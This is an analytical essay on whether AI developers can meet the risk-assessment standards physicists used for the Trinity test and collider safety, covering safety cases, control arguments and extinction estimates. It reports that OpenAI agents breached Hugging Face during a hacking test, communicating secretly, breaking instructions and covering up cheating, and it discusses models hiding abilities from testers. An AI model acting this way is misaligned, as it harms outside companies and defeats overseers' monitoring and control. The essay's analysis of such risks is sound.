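### What developers offered in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these an "aspirational north star". The company admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

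The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model inside or outside the company. The guidelines recommend training models not to cheat on tasks, isolating them from other systems and monitoring what they do. These measures are closer to the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA than to the physicists' calculations. They are meant to limit the damage if something goes wrong, because OpenAI can't show in advance that nothing will.

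Two episodes in July 2026 show how far developers are from predicting what their systems will do. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work for long periods. When some employees began using it, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, designed new tests based on the failures and allowed limited use again.

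In the other, more serious episode, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation of its research systems. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone.

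These are only two cases, and they became known because something went wrong, so we can't infer from them how often OpenAI's predictions fail. But they show that a major developer was mistaken about both a model's behaviour and the barriers around it. A safety case written in June 2026 that relied on the same tests and isolation would have been wrong.

In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller systems to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Small trials are a sensible precaution, and biologists used them in the 1970s. But without a theory that connects small systems to large ones, OpenAI can't be sure that a danger in a large system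 would also appear in a small one.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases of its own, but it wrote that it could not yet "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During training it therefore depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, it has moved from inability arguments to control arguments and is not ready to depend on trustworthiness. Several layers of protection are safer than one, provided that no single mistake or clever system can defeat them all.

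Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks from them. It rated the risk of misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed some of the earlier reports, including one on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Outside reviews make a company's judgement more credible. But unlike the physicists' published limits, a rating of "low" is not a number, so nobody can multiply it by the number of people at risk.

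### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the physicist who worked with Nick Bostrom on doomsday risks, proposed in a 2025 paper with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI companies estimate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

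The name is based on Pearl Buck's doubtful story about the atomic bomb. The Guardian also misreports Compton's odds in that story as one in three million instead of three in a million, which is nine times higher.

The method differs from the 1946 calculation in a more important way. Tegmark and his students measured how present-day AI systems perform in small experiments and extended the trend to far more capable ones. Such an extension depends heavily on the formula that researchers choose. Suppose that a system fails 1 per cent of the time, that a system ten times as large fails 2 per cent of the time, and that one a hundred times as large fails 4 per cent of the time. If the rate doubles with each tenfold increase in size, a system a million times as large will fail 64 per cent of the time. But the formula

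failure rate = 1 + x/2 + x²/2 per cent

where x is the number of tenfold increases, fits the same three results exactly and gives only 22 per cent. The experiments can't show which formula is right, and at that size both could be wrong.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also went far beyond any experiment when they considered air at 10 MeV. But they used laws for collisions and radiation that already applied at those energies, rather than extending a trend in how cooler air behaves, and they made worst-case assumptions where they lacked a measurement. Their energy balance also shows what would have to be true for the conclusion to fail, such as a cross section above 3.2 barns. A trend fitted to data from existing AI systems has no comparable safeguard if AI systems start to behave in a new way.

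Possible mistakes in the argument raise a very low estimate, as Ord and colleagues showed, but they can lower a high one. Suppose that there is an even chance that Tegmark's argument is sound, and that the risk would be 10 per cent if it were not. Then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

so the overall risk falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent. That would still be an extraordinary risk to take. The 90 per cent figure is too uncertain to use as a measurement, but a warning does not need the precision that an assurance does.

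Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a value, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules. It would be more convincing if the companies used different methods, because estimates that all extended the same kind of trend would share its weaknesses.

### How far narrow claims can go

A developer can make a much stronger argument about whether a particular model can do a particular task. The claim is about a specific danger, and testers can examine the model itself instead of relying on a general theory. They can also train it for the task and give it more help than real users would have.

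| Condition | "This model cannot do this task" | "Advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|
| Specified mechanism | Yes | No, there are many possible routes |
| Laws tested under similar conditions | No, but direct tests partly replace them | Only for some average results of training |
| Upper limit on the unknown quantity | In part, from tests with extra training and help | No |
| Wide margin | Yes, if the model fails at much easier tasks | Unknown |
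| More intense natural experiment | No, though a harder test can partly replace it | No |
| Objects that do not adapt | Roughly, for a weak model over a short period | No |

The margin can be large. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps and a model succeeds at each step 20 per cent of the time, even with special training. If it has one attempt at each and the results are independent, its chance of completing the project is

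0.2¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in 10 million. Testers could have underestimated the model considerably and the conclusion would still hold. For a model that can't manage even the easiest step, the argument is stronger still. Nobody needs a theory of deep learning to be confident that a small program for sorting photographs can't design a weapon.

This kind of margin can disappear quickly, however. If a later model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the project is 35 per cent. Even the original model would have about a 32 per cent chance if it could recognise its failures and try each step ten times. OpenAI found that persistence gave its long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so testers have to give a model as much time and as many attempts as it will have in use.

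Developers can therefore defend an inability claim only for a stated model, task and period, and must test again when any of these changes. They also lose the argument once the model acquires the ability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra models might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it required its strictest security for all work with them. It could no longer argue that those models were safe because they were bad at hacking, although it might still argue that they lacked other dangerous abilities.

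## Does the lack of such an argument count against building advanced AI?

Developers can make a good case that a particular model can't do a particular dangerous task, but nobody has a comparable case about advanced AI in general. Some people think this is reason enough to stop building it. Others reply that the fear is too vague to count as evidence. They disagree mainly about whether builders must show the technology is safe or critics must first show it is dangerous.

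### The builders' duty to show safety

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström grants that a useful AI model is worth far more than five minutes. But he thinks the companies have an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because they might kill everyone on Earth, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, and the companies, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

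He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and accepts that others may dispute this. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that demand doesn't depend on his estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The makers of those products have to show that the risk is low, so a maker who had no idea of the risk would fail that requirement too.

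Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with methods like today's would kill everyone, and they want an international ban. They claim to know the outcome, which requires evidence beyond the lack of a safety argument. Someone can reject their claim and still agree with Häggström that the builders have not shown enough.

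Häggström would ignore a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction. At one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. His own is 2 per cent, which by the same arithmetic is 160 million expected deaths. He would accept that risk because humanity faces other dangers, and AI might save us from them.

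This reasoning is a stronger case for building AI eventually than for building it now. Suppose other dangers have a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity this century, and safe AI would halve that. The gain of 2.5 percentage points would justify a 2 per cent risk from AI. Now suppose that ten more years of safety research would cut the risk from AI to 1 per cent. Waiting would give up about a tenth of the gain, or 0.25 points, but reduce the risk by a full point. These figures are invented, and waiting would look worse if the research achieved little or if less careful developers used the time to get ahead.

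### Fears that nobody can calculate

Mookie Tenembaum, a columnist for Diario Las Américas, draws the opposite lesson from the atomic bomb. Teller specified which nuclei he feared would react and how, so Bethe could check the idea on a blackboard. Today's warnings describe a chain in which an AI system becomes more capable, gains autonomy, deceives its supervisors, gathers resources, escapes control and causes a catastrophe. Tenembaum says that every step is debatable and none has a number. He predicts that no laboratory will ever publish a reproducible calculation of extinction risk, because he thinks there is nothing to count.

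The published percentages express personal confidence and, as he says, are not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A political scientist explains in *We're all going to die?* that lottery odds come from a known distribution, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to build one.

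Tenembaum's own chain shows how sensitive these guesses are. If each of the six steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole chain is

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent

If each step has a probability of 70 per cent, the overall probability is about 12 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 53 per cent. Two people who differ moderately about each step can therefore reach very different overall probabilities.

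But a risk that nobody can calculate is not necessarily small. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" but still says it would be unwise to dismiss the fear. A reassuringly low estimate is no better supported by calculation than an estimate of 10 per cent.

Another reason Tenembaum doubts deliberate extermination is that a machine, like a screwdriver, wants nothing. But he concedes that a system without desires can pursue a goal that a person has set. This weakens his case, because such a system might still do enormous damage. In their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated secretly, broke their instructions and covered up cheating. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of AI doom, explains these tactics as habits that training had rewarded. So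 some of the early steps in Tenembaum's chain have already happened on a small scale, whether or not the agents wanted anything, but the later steps have not.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that this standard should apply to a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. It adds that an outcome's severity is little guide to its probability, and that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable. This is a good reason not to base policy on a guessed probability of extinction multiplied by the world's 8 billion people.

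However, the article's model is the ignition question, and in that case the critic, Teller, did not have to provide extraordinary evidence. His calculation was rough and had a serious omission, but the builders of the bomb still investigated the danger themselves, in the article's words, "until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". If AI developers followed that example, they would have to investigate the danger themselves, and the decision would have to wait for the result.

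Scientists have also taken precautions against dangers they could not calculate, such as germs from the Moon and recombinant DNA. Neither danger appeared, but these cases show that responsible people have not treated the lack of a risk estimate as permission to go ahead.

A better test of a fear is whether specialists can refute it. Bethe quickly found what was wrong with Teller's idea. Perry Metzger, who chairs a group that opposes heavy regulation of AI, says in The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade* (2026) that the array of threats "does not cohere when you try to examine it". If he is right, someone should be able to write down the flaw in a form that other specialists accept, as Bethe did, but so far nobody has.

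### Would the same standard have stopped earlier technologies?

A common complaint is that nothing new would have passed so strict a test. The complaint is fair if the test requires everyone's informed consent. Häggström considers whether AI companies need such consent, as a doctor needs a patient's. He concludes that giving each person a veto would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich, and prefers a democratic decision by well-informed voters.

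A duty to rule out global catastrophe is much narrower. Nobody had proposed a way for the steam engine or the telephone to end human life, so their inventors would have had nothing to rule out. The duty would have applied to the atomic bomb and the colliders, where the safety work took few people and did not stop any project. A few theorists studied whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, four physicists wrote the RHIC review, and Giddings and Mangano spent nine months on black holes.

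A strict rule would have been a greater burden on Apollo. It would have kept the astronauts on Earth until NASA had a better quarantine or had tested samples brought back by robots, to avoid a danger that almost certainly did not exist. The complaint therefore has some force when scientists can't answer the question quickly.

AI looks more like Apollo than like the colliders in this respect. The physics cases are few, and each concerned whether one kind of event could happen. A general safety argument for AI might take decades or prove impossible, and people would go without the technology's benefits while they waited for one.

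Nuclear power shows that an industry can operate under demanding standards set in advance. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, the safety specialist Sofia Guerra credits the industry's safety to the time it spends on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the limits on acceptable risk were developed during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they reject competition with China as a reason to abandon such limits for AI. But even a serious reactor accident leaves people alive to learn from it, so licensing a reactor is easier than ruling out an event that must never happen once.

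The standard can also be too weak. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants for more than forty years before chemists realised, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A rule that applies only when somebody has proposed a route to disaster would have allowed those sales.

### What standard did the physicists meet?

People who want AI developers to meet the physicists' standard may mean a proof that disaster is impossible, a numerical limit on its probability, or agreement among specialists.

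| Case | Proof | Limit on the probability | Agreement among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, before Trinity | No, the argument relied on extrapolation | No, only a safety margin | Yes, among those who had worked on it |
| Vacuum decay at RHIC | No | Yes, as low as 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | Yes |
| Strangelets at RHIC | No | Yes, but Kent disputed it | On the conclusion, though not on the limits |
| Stable black holes at the LHC | No | No, only growth times and the survival of stars | Nearly, though Plaga dissented |

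None of these arguments was a mathematical proof, since each assumed that some physical theory or some interpretation of evidence from nature was correct. When Bethe called ignition "impossible", he meant that it would contradict physics he had every reason to trust. Numerical limits came later and only for some dangers, and no authority had set an acceptable limit beforehand. Requiring AI developers to provide a proof, or a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, would therefore hold them to a standard that the bomb and collider analyses did not all meet.

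In all the earlier cases, specialists came close to agreeing, and their agreement was meaningful because it was based on calculations that a critic could check. Specialists are not close to agreeing about AI. Axios reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from 99.99 per cent, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 per cent.

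There is more agreement about existing systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that they could not cause humanity to lose control. A developer could reasonably cite this to defend a current product, but it is much less useful for defending a plan to train a more capable successor.

### Development in stages

Developers could build more capable systems gradually, with limits on what comes next, instead of stopping or carrying on as before. Plaga's proposal to raise the LHC's energy in steps was a version of this. Breakthrough Journal likens tests of AI models to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails. On this view, an alarming result is a sign that the process works.

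The comparison with aircraft testing holds only if failures stay inside the test. A prototype that crashes may kill its crew, but it doesn't endanger every other aircraft. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and they harmed an outside company because they were poorly contained.

Häggström sees further problems with relying on tests. People keep discovering new abilities in a model for months after its release. A model that understands its situation might hide its abilities, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that it can't or won't deceive them. Testing whether a model is dangerously good at manipulating people also puts the testers at risk, because somebody has to talk to it. Häggström calls testing of this kind "largely circular". That is too harsh for weak models, which show little ability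 to deceive and can be tested without much danger, but it fits strong ones.

The risk also recurs with each new model. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below a half at the 35th. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.06 per cent. The risks are probably not independent, because models share training methods, and a method that has worked many times deserves some trust. But each model is more capable than the last, so earlier successes are weaker evidence about its safety.

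Yampolskiy says in The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025) that controlling AI would take a "perpetual safety device" covering every model that any company ever makes. The physicists at Trinity had to be right about only one explosion, and their answer also applied to later explosions of similar size.

Biologists in the 1970s could work in stages more easily than AI developers can, because they studied much the same bacteria for years, while AI developers keep replacing the models they study. A staged programme could address this by setting in advance which test results would stop the next model, and by leaving enough time between models to act on those results. Lowy Institute's *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet* calls slowing AI unrealistic and instead proposes better ways to detect and report misbehaviour. Reporting would help with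 failures that people can recover from, but it offers little protection against an irrecoverable failure unless someone also has the power to stop the next step.

### How people used the Trinity story in 2026

Nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison in AI policy, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both sides of the dispute also cite, often incorrectly, the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

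Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared AI development to the first atomic bomb test in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition. He wrote that the Manhattan Project thought the test might set fire to the oxygen in the air and ran it anyway. He fears that competition with China will lead AI developers to take similar gambles. The physicists were in fact worried about nitrogen, and they had concluded well before the test that it would not ignite.

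Other cases in this history better support Zhao's concern about competition. By Compton's account, he and Oppenheimer continued work on the bomb in 1942, while the question was still open, because they feared a German bomb. NASA, in a race with the Soviet Union, certified a quarantine laboratory that was not ready.

The 1946 calculation gave a safety factor, which was only 1.6 at its lowest. Tenembaum therefore goes too far in the other direction from Zhao when he writes in Diario Las Américas that a true calculation gives a yes or a no. He also expects real harm from AI to resemble the Castle Bravo test, where he says the designers overlooked lithium-7. Scientists at Los Alamos now doubt that explanation.

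Häggström makes a different mistake. He places the 1946 report before the Trinity test, although it was written a year after, and quotes its call for further work as a doubt that the project ignored. He compares it with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of gathering resources and copying itself, and also asked for more research. OpenAI did release GPT-4 with that question open.

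The atmosphere did not burn because of how nitrogen behaves, which is not evidence about AI. Yet opponents of regulation, according to a column in Mint, cite that outcome to argue that today's fears about AI belong to the "exotic fears" that accompany every breakthrough. Counting other false alarms doesn't strengthen their argument much. Fears about ignition, strangelets, vacuum decay, black holes, lunar germs and recombinant DNA all came to nothing, but six harmless cases out of six are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of disaster as high as 39 per cent. The count is also biased, because nobody would be here to add a real disaster to the list.

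Another reason to reject the comparison, given in the Mint column, is that only a few of the bomb's scientists feared ignition, while all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that AI may bring about physical disaster. "All" is an exaggeration, given LeCun's views, but the two groups do differ. The bomb physicists grew more confident as they studied the danger, while several leading AI developers have studied the risks of AI and remain worried.

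Both sides also tend to forget that the ignition question was narrow. The physicists showed that an explosion would not ignite the air, but no calculation about nitrogen could have shown that the world would be safe with nuclear weapons in it. Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out human extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Like the physicists, RAND relied on an upper limit, which still allows hundreds of millions of deaths, perhaps billions.

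The same gap could arise with AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, but AI could still make war more likely by fuelling an arms race, causing miscalculation and leaving leaders less time to think. Even a sound argument that an AI system would never launch a weapon by itself would not rule out those dangers.
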